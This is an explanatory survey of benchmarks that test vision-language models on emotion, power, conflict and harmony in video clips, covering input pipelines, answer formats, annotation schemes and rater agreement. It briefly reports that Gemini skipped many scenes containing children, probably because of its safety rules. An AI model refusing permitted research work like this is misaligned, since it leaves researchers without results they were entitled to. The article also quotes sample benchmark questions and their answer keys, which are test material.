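# Benchmarks for social and emotional understanding in vision-language models

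## What a social video benchmark asks of a model

A social video benchmark is a standard test of how well an AI model understands people interacting. It consists of short video clips, questions about the people in them, and the answers or ratings that the test's builders count as correct. The questions may be about things a camera doesn't record directly, such as what a person feels, why she laughed at a particular moment, which of two people has more power, or whether a conversation that sounds friendly really is. Researchers test many models on the same clips and compare their scores.

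Part of the demand for social video benchmarks comes from engineers who want machines to work around people. *Social Caption* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, gives assistive robots as an example. The rest comes from affective computing, the study of human emotion with computers. Its older systems could give only the kind of answer they were trained to give, often one label from a short list of emotions. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how large language models eased this limit by letting researchers ask questions and get answers in ordinary words. Tests could then move from the emotion on one face to questions about a whole scene.

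A scene is harder to interpret than a face because the evidence is scattered across speech, expressions, gestures and gaze. Lee, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Social AI* that expressions and gestures often clarify ambiguous words, and that a glance can show whom a speaker is addressing. A tester has to get this evidence into the model before asking any questions, and some of it is lost in the process.

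### From the scene to the input

Social video benchmarks test vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. Here the term also covers models that take sound, which papers often call multimodal large language models. Most have a vision encoder, which turns pictures into numbers, and a connecting module, which converts those numbers into something a language model can process alongside text. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the question, the evidence and the answer so far. Wu and colleagues note that the input text can be either instructions to the model or evidence about the scene, such as a record of the dialogue.

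In a thirty-second clip invented for illustration, an employee asks a manager for Friday off. The manager smiles and says, "I can't approve that this time." The employee looks down for half a second and says, "That's fine." Someone who read only the words would think the exchange was harmonious, but someone who watched the clip would notice strain.

Whether a model can pick up the strain depends first on frame sampling, which turns a video into a limited number of still pictures. Mathur and colleagues sampled one picture per second, which would give thirty pictures of the invented clip and an even chance of catching the employee's look if it starts at a random moment. *PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how two people stand in relation to each other, took eight evenly spaced pictures from clips of about thirty seconds, which would lower that chance to about 13 percent.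 *VIBE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser, 2025) ran emotion-recognition trials on clips shorter than four seconds and took thirty pictures from each, more than seven per second. Thirty was the most that the most limited of its models could accept.

Even a frame captured at the right moment doesn't show movement. In a single frame, a nod looks like a tilted head, and a smile that fades too early looks like any other smile.

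Speech usually reaches the model as a transcript, often with times and speaker labels. Speech-recognition software typically makes the transcript; Mathur and colleagues used WhisperX. The transcript doesn't record tone, so "That's fine" looks the same whether the employee says it brightly or flatly. Times preserve a little of what is lost, such as a long pause before the reply. Speaker labels can change the meaning of a line. If the software attributes "That's fine" to the manager, the refusal reads as consent.

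Some clips also contain on-screen text, such as captions the uploader added. To deal with this, Kong, Zu and colleagues (2026) made three versions of the TikTok and YouTube clips in their *SIV-Bench* test: the original, one with the dialogue added as subtitles, and one with all on-screen text removed. They made the subtitles by running speech recognition and then having a GPT model translate the result into English. Translation can also change the tone of what was said, for example by making a grudging phrase sound cheerful.

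Testers have made opposite choices about whether to give models the sound itself. Mathur and colleagues left it out for every model, because most of the openly available models they tested could not take it. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *PsycheMME*, gave each model the richest input its interface supports. Google's Gemini models therefore received the video with its sound track, while Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT received sampled pictures and a transcript. Models that could not take video received one picture per second, up to 64. Leaving out sound for every model compares them on equal evidence. Giving each model its richest input is closer to how a customer would use it, but a gap between two scores may then arise because only one model received sound. Readers therefore need to know which policy produced a published score.

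Human viewers miss some of this information too. Nobody watching the invented clip can know whether the employee has already asked four times this month. Footage from a wearable camera also leaves out information, since the wearer is often out of the picture. *MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) uses such footage to test whether models can work out the wearer's part in a conversation from the speech and behaviour of everyone else.

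### Three ways to answer

Most social video benchmarks are multiple-choice. One question in Social-IQ 2.0, a widely used benchmark from 2023, is "Why is the man nodding while he is speaking?" The options are that he is trying to stay awake, that he has a neck problem, that he wants to show agreement with the other man, and that he is a good listener. The third is marked correct, though most people could guess it without the clip. The model replies with a letter, and a program checks it.

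For the invented clip, a question about emotion in this format could be:

*How does the employee feel about the manager's answer? (A) Relieved. (B) Disappointed, but unwilling to show it. (C) Amused. (D) Indifferent.*

The key is B. Option D is there for a model that goes by the words alone.

The number of options varies a good deal. Kong and colleagues mostly offer five, but their questions about the relationship shown in a video list fourteen types, from couple to coach and player. Du and colleagues mix ordinary choice questions with yes-or-no questions and with items where the model picks the description that best matches the clip. Some questions in Hu and colleagues' test have several right options, and a model that misses one or adds a wrong one gets no credit. Chakraborty and colleagues tell the model which cue is in the clip, such as a smile, and ask which of two readings of it is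 right. In one of their scenes, a man smiles with tears in his eyes while the woman beside him pats his leg. The model only has to tell that smile from a happy one, which is very close to the problem of the smiling manager.

A rating scale suits qualities that come in degrees. Zhang and colleagues have the model give a whole number from −2 to +2 for how one person in the clip stands towards another. On their power scale +2 means that the person being rated holds complete control, as a judge does when sentencing a defendant. Zero means equals, and −2 means that the other side holds complete control. A typical item names a direction, for instance from the woman to the man, and the reverse direction is a separate rating that need not mirror the first. The question about power in the invented clip fits this format:

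*From −2 (the manager has complete control) to +2 (the employee has complete control), where does the employee stand towards the manager?*

The correct answer is −1, since the manager decides but the employee was free to ask. Zhang and colleagues give an employee facing an executive as an example of −1. Rated from the manager's side, the same moment gets +1. The format requires finer judgement than it first appears to. On the researchers' separate scale for pleasantness, warm smiles are among the signs of +1 and forced smiles among the signs of −1, so detecting a smile is not enough for a model to choose between them.

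In the third format the model writes a description and nobody supplies any options. Mathur and colleagues do this in two ways. For holistic social analysis, the model describes the whole interaction under set headings, one of which covers emotional dynamics, power dynamics, and conflict or harmony. For directed social analysis, it describes only what bears on a given question, so that the question about the nodding man, for instance, comes back without its four options. Raters then mark each description on six criteria worth up to five points, for a maximum of 30. On the invented clip the question about conflict or harmony could be:

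*Describe any conflict, disagreement or harmony between the two people, and say what in the clip shows it.*

A good answer would report that the exchange stays polite, that the employee wanted something and did not get it, and that the lowered eyes do not fit the words "That's fine." A weak answer would report a friendly talk between colleagues. Both are fluent, and a program that compares answer letters cannot tell them apart, so they have to be graded by a person or by a model judge, a model that grades another model's answer against a rubric. Mathur and colleagues needed about 100 hours of raters' time to grade ten models on 50 clips. Hu and colleagues combine 890 choice questions with 110 that call for a short written answer, and they require the model to give brief reasons for both kinds.

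Multiple-choice questions remain the most common because they are easy to mark and leave no room for argument about the marking. However, they include the right answer among the options, so a model that would never have noticed the employee's disappointment may still recognise it as the best of four suggestions.

### From Social-IQ to the tests of 2026

The first of these benchmarks was Social-IQ, which Amir Zadeh and colleagues published in 2019. *Recent Advances in Video Question Answering* (2021), a review, reports that it has 1,250 YouTube videos of unscripted situations, 7,500 questions and 52,500 answers. Each question has four right answers and three wrong ones, for totals of 30,000 and 22,500. In testing, a model has to pick the one right answer from a set that also contains either one or three wrong ones. *DeSIQ* (2023), a study of biases in the dataset, counts only 6,090 questions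 in the released version.

Social-IQ 2.0 kept only the format with one right answer and three wrong ones. Nearly half of its videos overlap with the original's, but almost all the questions are new. It also includes the raw video and sound, while the original release had only features (measurements computed from the footage in advance). For vision-language models, that was the more important change, because they need the images. Sources disagree about the benchmark's size. *DeSIQ* counts 7,102 questions, including 943 in the validation set that Mathur and colleagues later used, while Kong and colleagues list a round 6,000 questions on 1,000 clips.

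Many more tests appeared from 2025 on. *Social Genome* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasoning behind an answer. It includes 1,486 human chains of reasoning, whose 5,777 steps refer to things seen, said or heard in the clip or to outside knowledge. Other teams focused on emotion, and Wu and colleagues list several of their benchmarks. In the table, a dash means that the count covers only questions or samples.

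| Benchmark | Year | Clips | Questions | Answer format | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-IQ | 2019 | 1,250 | 7,500 | Choice of 2 or 4 | *Recent Advances in Video Question Answering* |
| Social-IQ 2.0 | 2023 | 1,000 | 7,102 | Choice of 4 | Kong and colleagues; *DeSIQ* |
| Social Genome | 2025 | 272 | 1,486 | Choice, with written reasoning | Mathur and colleagues |
| VIBE | 2025 | – | 994 | Choice of 2 | Chakraborty and colleagues |
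| EmoBench-M | 2025 | – | 5,646 | Choice, free text | Wu and colleagues |
| MoMentS | 2025 | – | 2,344 | Choice | Wu and colleagues |
| MME-Emotion | 2026 | – | 6,500 | Label, free text | Wu and colleagues |
| HumanSense | 2026 | – | 3,882 | Choice, rating | Wu and colleagues |
| SIV-Bench | 2026 | 2,792 | 5,455 | Choice, mostly of 5 | Kong and colleagues |
| PIVOTS-Bench | 2026 | 191 | 765 on each of 6 scales, plus 483 | Rating; choice for the 483 | Zhang and colleagues |
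| Social Caption | 2026 | 145 | 943 | Choice of 4, two kinds of description | Mathur and colleagues |
| PsycheMME | 2026 | 630 | 1,000 | Choice, short written answer | Hu and colleagues |
| MSIU-Bench | 2026 | 4,260 | 40,417 (8,116 for testing) | Choice, yes or no | Du and colleagues |

Some of the tests in these thirteen rows share footage. Social Genome and Social Caption take their clips from Social-IQ 2.0, and 121 of the 191 videos in PIVOTS-Bench come from it too. A model that does well on all of these has therefore been tested on largely the same pool of footage. Zhang and colleagues also say they cannot rule out that models were trained on their source videos.

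## How emotion, power, conflict and harmony are defined for a test

Two people can agree that someone in a clip is "upset" or "in charge" and mean different things by those words. Benchmark builders therefore have to define each quality precisely enough that raters working separately will label a clip the same way. Benchmarks define these qualities quite differently, so an answer that is correct under one definition can be wrong under another, or not be an option.

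### Emotion

The simplest way to define emotions for a test is to use a fixed list. *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) describes film characters with six emotions: love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear. The list comes from a 1987 study by the psychologist Phillip Shaver and colleagues, and raters could choose several emotions for each character in a scene. Such a list is easy to use but coarse. The employee who is refused Friday off in the invented clip seems disappointed, but disappointment isn't on the list. A rater would probably choose sadness, which is also the label for a mourner at a funeral.

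A scale can record how strong a feeling is, so it can separate irritation from rage, which a list of emotions such as anger and sadness can't. Zhang and colleagues rate how pleasant an interaction is from −2 (hostile or harmful) to +2 (safe and joyful). They cite the psychologist James Russell, whose 1980 model arranges emotions in a circle by how pleasant and how energetic they are, but their own test has no scale for energy. Someone who shouts and someone who keeps a cold silence can therefore both get −2. A pleasantness scale also can't separate anger from sadness, as a list of emotions can.

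Raters also need to know whose emotion they are marking. Expressed emotion is what a person in the clip shows, and evoked emotion is what the clip makes a viewer feel. A viewer who watches the manager turn the employee down might feel indignant, though the employee shows only disappointment.

A test can confuse a speaker's feelings with those of the people being described, or of the viewer. *V-ALPHASOCIAL* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced V-Social, a benchmark with a question about how a television reporter feels about the length of reunions between families from North and South Korea. The worked solution is "Disappointed, wishes there was more". In the transcript, however, the reporter says that the families will have twelve hours instead of the usual eleven, and that the North's agreement looks like a good sign. Disappointment fits the families better, or a viewer moved by their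 story.

Even when the question is clear, a face is uncertain evidence of a feeling. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues concluded in their research review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the pattern varies a lot between cultures, situations and people in the same situation. A scowl can also mean something else, such as concentration. Kong and colleagues allow for this in SIV-Bench by treating facial expressions and emotions as separate topics. They class recognising an expression as part of understanding the visible scene, and working out an emotion as reasoning about something that can't be seen.

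*The Six Components of Social Interactions* (Hoppler, Segerer and Nikitin, 2022) makes the same distinction in sorting thousands of short diary entries about people's encounters with others. It uses the heading "emotion" for the writer's feelings and "perceived emotion" for the other person's, because the writer could only judge those from outside. In the entry "Car driver gave me the finger", the researchers coded the driver's perceived emotion as anger. Nobody asked the driver, who may have been angry or may have been showing off to a passenger.

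Raters know the people in a benchmark clip only from what the clip shows, so the answer key records the emotions that observers perceive. Suppose an employee in a clip looks down because a phone buzzed, and the raters see disappointment. "Disappointed" is then the correct answer, and a model that somehow guessed the truth would lose the point. Some of these tests use film scenes, which have no felt emotion to check because the character doesn't exist and the actor's mood doesn't matter. A high score on emotion questions means that a model agrees with observers about how people seem to feel.

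### Six scales for a relationship

Power, conflict and harmony exist between people, so a rater has to mark a relationship. Zhang and colleagues started from a 1976 study of how people perceive relationships, by the psychologists Myron Wish, Morton Deutsch and Susan Kaplan. They took four dimensions from it (power, involvement, objective and stance) and added valence (pleasantness) and permanence. PIVOTS-Bench is named after the initials, with T for time. They argue for using dimensions because ordinary labels leave out too much. In their opening example, two clips each show a parent and child, but one pair is warm and cooperative and the other is tense and adversarial.

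The rating guide describes each of the five levels on a scale and gives a typical relationship and signs to look for. Many of the signs are visible or audible. At −1 on power, for example, a person nods often, hedges and takes up little space. The guide also lists "psychological observables", such as slight performance anxiety at the same level. Raters can't observe anxiety directly in a video and have to infer it from the visible signs, so the guide mixes perceived emotion with felt emotion.

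Zhang and colleagues score each direction separately because two people in one conversation have different roles and know different things, so they may come away with different beliefs about it. Written as a formula, the task is to find the score *R* for how person A regards person B on dimension α:

*R* = arg max *p*(*r* | *V*, *U*, *D*), with *r* in {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}

Here *V* is the video, *U* is the conversation, and *D* specifies the direction (from A to B) and the dimension. The model should choose the most probable of the five scores given all three.

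The table shows the ends and middle of each scale, with examples from the guide, then gives ratings for the invented clip in both directions.

| Dimension | −2 | 0 | +2 | Employee towards manager | Manager towards employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Other person in complete control (victim to oppressor) | Equals (co-authors) | Oneself in complete control (judge to defendant) | −1 | +1 |
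| Involvement | Very superficial (one-time cashier) | Polite and role-based (ordinary colleagues) | Very intense (close friends) | 0 | 0 |
| Valence | Very unpleasant (being bullied) | Neutral (routine status meeting) | Very pleasant (celebratory dinner) | −1 | +1 |
| Objective | Purely a task (pilot and air traffic control) | Mixed (director and lead actor) | Purely social (family relaxing at home) | −1 | −1 |
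| Permanence | One-time (asking for directions) | Uncertain (new dating partners) | Permanent (parents and children) | +1 | +1 |
| Stance | Highly competitive (lawyers in a trial) | Neither helping nor hindering (strangers working in one place) | Highly cooperative (doubles tennis pair) | 0 | 0 |

Involvement and objective are easy to rate. The two talk politely and only about work, which fits 0 on involvement, and the guide's example of −1 on objective is a manager and a new hire. Permanence takes more guesswork because the clip doesn't show how long the two have worked together, and only the phrase "this time" hints that they expect to continue. A rater who gives +1 is mostly relying on general knowledge about jobs.

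Scoring both directions is especially useful for valence. The employee's short reply and lowered eyes fit −1. The manager, who smiled and heard "That's fine," may well think the conversation went smoothly, which fits +1. A single rating for the pair would have to average the two to 0, the score for a dry exchange of facts, which is wrong for both people. A rater who thinks the manager's smile is forced would give the manager −1 instead.

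The evidence for conflict and harmony, neither of which has its own scale among the six, is split between valence, which covers how the interaction feels, and stance, which covers whether the two people's goals fit together. This separation helps with cases such as opposing lawyers, who can be courteous while each tries to make the other lose. Zhang and colleagues also tell raters to ignore the other scales when they score one, so a deeply attached married couple in a furious argument gets +2 for involvement and −2 for valence.

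The invented clip doesn't fit the stance scale well, though. The employee wants Friday off and the manager won't allow it, which is a small conflict in the ordinary sense. But the guide's competitive levels describe rivals, such as salespeople on one team who keep their best tips to themselves, and the employee and manager aren't rivals. The clip therefore scores 0, and the stance score alone doesn't show that one person refused the other something. A tester who wants to measure everyday conflict with these scales also needs valence, and may still miss a refusal that both people take cheerfully.

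Conflict is also rare in the test. Each scale has 765 ratings. On the first, 555 are cooperative and 86 competitive, and on the second, 508 are pleasant and 110 unpleasant. On power, 544 are 0.

That lopsidedness makes it hard to tell how well raters can judge power. In Zhang and colleagues' check, raters gave identical power scores 86 percent of the time, among the highest rates for any scale. But Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.64 for power, the lowest of the six scales, against 0.81 overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figure to the many zeros, because when almost every score is the same, a few disagreements pull alpha down sharply. That is at least partly right, but raters may also agree easily that friends are equals and differ once someone is in charge. About 14 percent of the power scores were not identical, and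 only 29 percent of the scores in the test are anything other than 0. If all the disagreements concerned unequal pairs, which are the reason for having a power scale, raters would have differed on nearly half of them.

### Components, relationship types and skills

*Social Caption* rests on a different scheme, called APRACE, which is the one Hoppler and colleagues built from diaries. They worked from 5,676 short descriptions that 708 people across Germany had written over a week, each day about their most positive and most negative encounter. The researchers grouped similar entries, filled gaps from earlier classifications, and arrived at six components:

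- Actor: the person writing, including that person's motives and emotions.
- Partner: the other people, including their motives and emotions as the writer perceives them.
- Relation: what kind of relationship it is, who is dominant and how close the people are.
- Activities: what they do and how they communicate.
- Context: the place, the occasion and how long it lasts.
- Evaluation: whether the encounter was pleasant, wanted and as expected.

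They then found that the scheme fitted all 1,899 descriptions from another 303 people, who wrote about their latest encounter instead of their best and worst.

APRACE lists what a description can contain but has no scale for how much power or conflict there is. The coders in the first study agreed very well (an average of 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure), but only on whether a writer had mentioned a topic such as dominance. Dominance and the emotions of either person each made up less than 1 percent of the typical description in that study. Diaries are therefore good evidence that people sometimes find power worth mentioning, but weak evidence about how to judge it.

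Mathur and colleagues changed the scheme when they turned it into a rubric for written descriptions of video. They say they chose APRACE partly because it comes from observers' descriptions, but the diarists described encounters they had taken part in. They also put emotions, power, and conflict or harmony together under evaluation. In the original, dominance belongs to relation, emotions belong to actor and partner, and evaluation is the diarist's judgment of the encounter.

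In the invented clip, the employee's diary might read "Asked my boss for Friday off, got turned down, pretended not to mind." The manager's might read "Quick chat with someone on my team," with no conflict in it. APRACE can describe both entries accurately. An outside observer has to write a single account of the scene and decide how much conflict it contained, a judgement neither diarist made. The rubric may still be good, but the diary studies don't show that onlookers can apply it consistently.

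Kong and colleagues sort relationships into types using relational models theory, which the anthropologist Alan Fiske set out in 1992. According to Fiske, people organise their dealings with each other in four basic ways. In communal sharing, people treat what they have as belonging to the group and don't keep count. In authority ranking, some people stand above others. In equality matching, people keep things even, for example by taking turns. In market pricing, they trade at a rate, as a buyer and seller do. Kong and colleagues divide these four models into the fourteen relationship types that their questions offer as answers. They keep only clips with one main kind of interaction, so they leave out, for instance, a large family of several generations posing for a photo.

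Relationship types make some questions easier to settle. The answer for the invented clip is boss and employee, and it would be the same if the manager had shouted or said yes. A type shows who normally has authority, while the power scale in PIVOTS-Bench is meant to capture who has it in a particular conversation. The two can differ, as when an employee threatens to resign on the eve of a deadline and the boss gives way.

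Kong and colleagues also include questions about emotions, intentions and attitudes, and they treat the relationship as background for answering them. The meaning of a long look depends on whether the people are colleagues or lovers, and criticism from a mentor differs from criticism from a stranger. A mistake about the relationship can therefore lead to misreading everything else in the clip.

Lin and colleagues divide the 956 questions in V-Social by skill: 334 cover understanding emotion, 201 social norms, 190 social relationships, 79 conflict resolution, 78 persuasion and influence, and 74 humour. Conflict therefore has its own category, with about 8 percent of the questions. There is no category for harmony or power, although persuasion comes close to power. Lin and colleagues justify the six skills by linking them to the psychologist Daniel Goleman's account of emotional intelligence.

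Lin and colleagues define conflict resolution as settling a disagreement in a way everyone involved can accept. In their sample question, a radio host wants to get rid of a co-worker named Rob because Rob "creeps me out", while a programme manager thinks Rob is the nicest man in the world. The model has to say what the manager should do. The correct answer is to call the human resources department and speak up for Rob, and the wrong options include ignoring the problem and firing Rob at once.

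A model could choose the right option without noticing how heated the conversation is, because calling human resources sounds like sensible advice. Another model could describe the quarrel perfectly but prefer a private talk with the host, which isn't among the options. The 79 questions are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can recognise conflict in a video. V-Social's other categories are also loosely defined. Its sample question on emotion asks how some children react when their mother comes home, and the answer, that they run to her and hug her, describes an action rather than an emotion.

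### Testing the definitions on film dialogue

Atif and colleagues, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, made power the main subject of their data. They took 100 scenes from films about everyday life, 38 in French and 62 in Egyptian Arabic, and avoided science fiction and action films. The annotators first completed a two-hour training session and two qualifying tasks. Two native speakers of the film's language then marked each scene separately, using the dialogue, a summary of the story so far and the video clip. In total, the annotators made 15,836 judgements.

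For each pair of characters, A and B, the raters marked whether A has more, less or the same power as B, and then rated B against A. They made each judgement twice, once as they thought the character saw it and once as they saw it themselves. This allows for a character who believes he is in charge when the audience can tell that he isn't. They marked social status in the same way.

They also marked what kind of power each character uses. Most of the seven types come from a well-known classification by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven:

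- Coercive: the ability to punish, as when a manager threatens to fire someone.
- Reward-based: the ability to give benefits, such as a bonus.
- Legitimate: a recognised position, such as a police officer's or a parent's.
- Expert: knowledge that others respect, such as a doctor's.
- Referent: personal qualities that others admire, such as a celebrity's charm.
- Informational: control of information, as with a journalist who has an exclusive.
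- Ideological: shared beliefs that move others to act, as with a religious leader.

The manager in the invented clip uses legitimate power. If the manager also hinted that asking again would look bad at the next pay review, that would add coercive power. The PIVOTS score might be +1 in both cases, so labeling the type of power adds information that the score lacks.

For conflict and harmony, Atif and colleagues' raters marked whether the characters' goals are aligned (they want the same thing), complementary (they want different things that help each other) or conflicting. This suits the invented clip better than the stance scale does, because the employee wants Friday off and the manager doesn't want to give it, so their goals conflict however politely they talk.

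The table below shows the agreement between the two human raters, and between human raters and two models given only text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A score of 1 is perfect agreement. For emotions and types of power, where raters could choose several labels, the score is the share of labels that two answers have in common. If one rater chose sadness and another chose sadness and anger, the score would be 0.5. The other rows use Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance. Where raters judged from two viewpoints, the table shows the first figure that Atif and colleagues report.

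| Judgement | French: two raters | French: Gemini | French: GPT | Arabic: two raters | Arabic: Gemini | Arabic: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether they know each other | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Goals aligned or conflicting | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Emotions | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
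| Types of power | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Difference in power | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Difference in status | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Human raters mostly agreed on visible facts but disagreed about who had more power. Atif and colleagues think some of this disagreement reflects real differences in how people see power, so it would be wrong to treat all of it as error. In their clearest case, a film about an abusive father, one rater saw a parent using his authority (legitimate power) and the other saw domination (coercive power). Referent power, or personal influence, caused the most disputes, usually because one rater saw it and the other saw no power at all.

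The split between visible facts and interpretation isn't exact. The Egyptian raters agreed more about differences in status (0.83) than about how educated the characters were (0.52), perhaps because education seldom comes up in dialogue. Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. Raters judged goals more than once, from different viewpoints, and agreement was 0.65 on one version and 0.94 on another in French, and 0.69 and 0.93 in Arabic. If raters disagree, a tester should therefore try asking the question differently before deciding that the quality itself is vague.

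The models came close to the human raters on whether characters knew each other, and Gemini did slightly better than the second human on goals in the French scenes. The models were far behind on power. The best of the six systems reached only 0.37 on differences in power in French and 0.28 in Arabic, whichever viewpoint the question took. The models also tended to call coercive and reward-based power legitimate, which in the film about the father would mean treating abuse as ordinary parental authority. In the Arabic scenes, several text-only models guessed that characters were Muslim from everyday phrases such as *Inshallah* ("God willing"), while the human raters often left religion blank for lack of evidence.

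Atif and colleagues also ran two systems with video, Gemini again and an open model called Molmo2, but the results don't show whether seeing the scene helps, because each system gave complete answers for only 55.7 percent of the items. Gemini often skipped scenes with children, probably because of its safety rules, and Molmo2 often mixed up the speakers. On the scenes it finished, Gemini agreed more closely with human raters about the characters' ages with video than with text (0.74 against 0.57 in French). On differences in power, it did about as well with video as with text in French and slightly worse in Arabic. Atif and colleagues expect their exact figures to become outdated quickly, and have published their prompts and data so that others can test newer models.

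### One correct answer, many raters

In *The Shape of Power*, French speakers rated the French films and Egyptians rated the Egyptian ones, so every disagreement in the data is between two people who share a language. The paper therefore doesn't measure how cultures differ in their view of power, and Atif and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about either culture. The disagreements still make it doubtful that a question about power has a single correct answer, even when both raters come from the same place.

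Using raters from different places adds further difficulty, some of it deliberate. Atif and colleagues told raters to apply their own culture's idea of when middle age begins and what counts as upper class. That makes sense for describing each film on its own terms, but the same label may mean different things in the two halves of the data.

In the invented clip, the lowered eyes are the main sign that "That's fine" isn't quite true. Where people lower their eyes out of respect for a superior, the same gesture is polite, and "Indifferent" or "Relieved" becomes a reasonable answer. The worked solution about Rob also assumes a workplace with a human resources department that staff trust.

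Test designers usually drop questions on which raters disagree. Kong and colleagues kept a question only if every rater assigned to it chose the same answer, though they admit that some clips may still have several plausible readings and that readings can depend on culture. Dropping disputed questions makes the answer key more dependable but also removes the hardest cases, and the evidence from film dialogue suggests that many of those would be about power.

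Unanimous ratings also show agreement only within the group that gave them. For PIVOTS-Bench, members of the research team corrected scores drafted by GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues report that these raters had similar cultural and linguistic backgrounds and that none was a native speaker of English, the language of the clips. Their agreement shows that people like them interpret the clips the same way, but viewers who grew up with the manners shown might interpret them differently.

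A correct answer in these tests is thus a record of what one group of people agreed on, and a published score is easier to interpret if the builders say who those people were. Builders can also keep the disagreement in the answer key. Zhang and colleagues describe SCRIPTS, a test based on dialogue from American and Korean films, whose "soft" labels record uncertainty about a relationship instead of forcing one answer. For the power question on the invented clip, a soft key might record that seven of ten raters chose −1 and three chose 0. A model that answered 0 would then get some credit, and one that answered +2 would get none. This requires more raters for every clip. Atif and colleagues had two per scene, which they say can't cover the range of reasonable views on who has power over whom.

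## Building the clips, questions and answer keys

After defining emotion, power and conflict, testers need footage that shows them, questions about the footage and an answer key. For *Social-IQ* (2019), Zadeh, Chan and colleagues did nearly all of this by hand, with 50 trained students working over 14 months. Newer teams leave much of the work to vision-language models, often the same ones they later test. This saves a lot of time, but the models' mistakes can end up in the answer key.

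### Choosing the footage

Film and television scenes are convenient because a scriptwriter has already decided what the characters feel, and the actors and editor work to make those feelings visible. A director filming the invented clip would probably cut to the employee's lowered eyes and hold the shot for two seconds, long enough to appear in the input of a model that gets one picture per second. On a phone camera across the room, the same look would last half a second and take up a few pixels. A model that does well on film scenes may therefore do worse with people who aren't performing.

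Famous films cause a different problem, because anyone who has seen the film knows what happens next and why, and a model may have learned the plot from reviews and summaries. Zadeh and colleagues chose ordinary YouTube videos partly because their annotators were unlikely to have seen them, and partly because unscripted events are harder to predict than a film's.

The dataset began with 2,000 videos in which software had found at least one face in 80 percent of the frames. Two trained annotators then checked whether each video showed a social situation, and 1,250 did. The face requirement guarantees some expressions to read, but it also excludes scenes where people turn their backs, as they might in a quarrel.

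Social-IQ 2.0 relaxed the preference for unscripted video. Its clips come from general YouTube videos, films and scenes inside passenger cars, according to its official page, CMU MultiComp Lab's *Social-IQ 2.0 Challenge @ ICCV 2023* (2023).

Kong and colleagues found the clips for SIV-Bench by searching TikTok and YouTube with terms that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each of their 14 relationship types. The terms covered friendly and hostile versions of each relationship, with words such as "encourage" and "fight". The searches returned about 5,000 clips, which the researchers reviewed themselves, keeping 2,792. A lot of the footage is acted, including film clips, commercials, animation and sketches in which one person plays every role.

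The search terms also affect which conflicts get into the test. A search for "fight" finds videos that their uploaders thought of as fights. Nobody would label the invented clip a fight, so quiet refusals are probably rarer in the test than in real offices.

Benchmark builders have the most control when they use scenes made for the test. Zhang and colleagues mention two tests, MMToM-QA and AGENT, that use computer-generated scenes. The programmer who sets a character's goal knows the correct answer to a question about it, but such scenes lack most of what makes real people hard to read. *HumanVBench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses stock footage from the website Pexels and public-domain films. People in stock footage often pose to illustrate a mood, so their emotions may be as easy to read as a film character's.

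Teams that use free footage can share the files. Kong and colleagues release only links, times and annotations, and Zhang and colleagues do the same for their YouTube videos. Users then download the clips themselves, and some clips disappear. The MultiComp Lab warned entrants about this in 2023 and promised to count only the test videos still on YouTube a week before its challenge closed. Two teams that test on such a benchmark a year apart may therefore use different clips.

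### Cutting and filtering

Where a clip starts and ends determines how much of the evidence it includes. If the invented clip started five seconds later, it would omit the request for Friday off, and "I can't approve that this time" could be about an expenses claim. Social-IQ 2.0 uses 60-second clips, which Zhang and colleagues cut to 30 seconds for PIVOTS-Bench. SIV-Bench clips average about 32 seconds, but most last only 10 to 20. Zhou and colleagues used software to split each video at scene changes and then filter the pieces by length, amount of movement and whether faces are visible in most frames.

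On-screen text is a common reason to reject a clip, because it can give away the answer. If the invented clip had "when your boss says no" written across it, a model could name the relationship by reading the words, without following the scene. One SIV-Bench video has "Buy and Sell" on the screen, and "transactional" is one of the benchmark's fourteen answer choices for relationship type. Kong and colleagues kept such videos but also made versions without the text, while Zhang and colleagues dropped Social-IQ clips with text overlays.

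Interviews can also give answers away, because a microphone and a studio desk show who asks the questions and who answers them. A model could give a standard rating for two people in those roles without following what they say. *Characterizing Datasets for Social Visual Question Answering, and the New TinySocial Dataset* (2020) lists seminars and news interviews among Social-IQ's sources. Zhang and colleagues removed news interviews from their Social-IQ clips to avoid visual giveaways. Kong and colleagues rejected interviews with scripted dialogue because these didn't fit any of the ordinary relationships they wanted. They also rejected videos of a person talking only to the camera.

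Zhang and colleagues then added 70 other YouTube videos, about 68 percent of which GPT-5 labeled as interviews. They had searched for persuasion, conflict resolution, former couples, estranged siblings and strangers with opposing views, which people often discuss in front of an interviewer. The researchers wanted these conversations because they are more restrained than the Social-IQ clips. But the people in them know they are being filmed, and a producer may have arranged the meeting, so it makes sense that Zhang and colleagues report scores for the two groups of clips separately.

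### Transcribing and naming the speakers

Zadeh and colleagues provided manual transcripts with detailed timestamps for all their videos. The speech-recognition software that later teams use is cheaper but doesn't identify which person on screen is talking, so a person or another program has to match each voice to a face.

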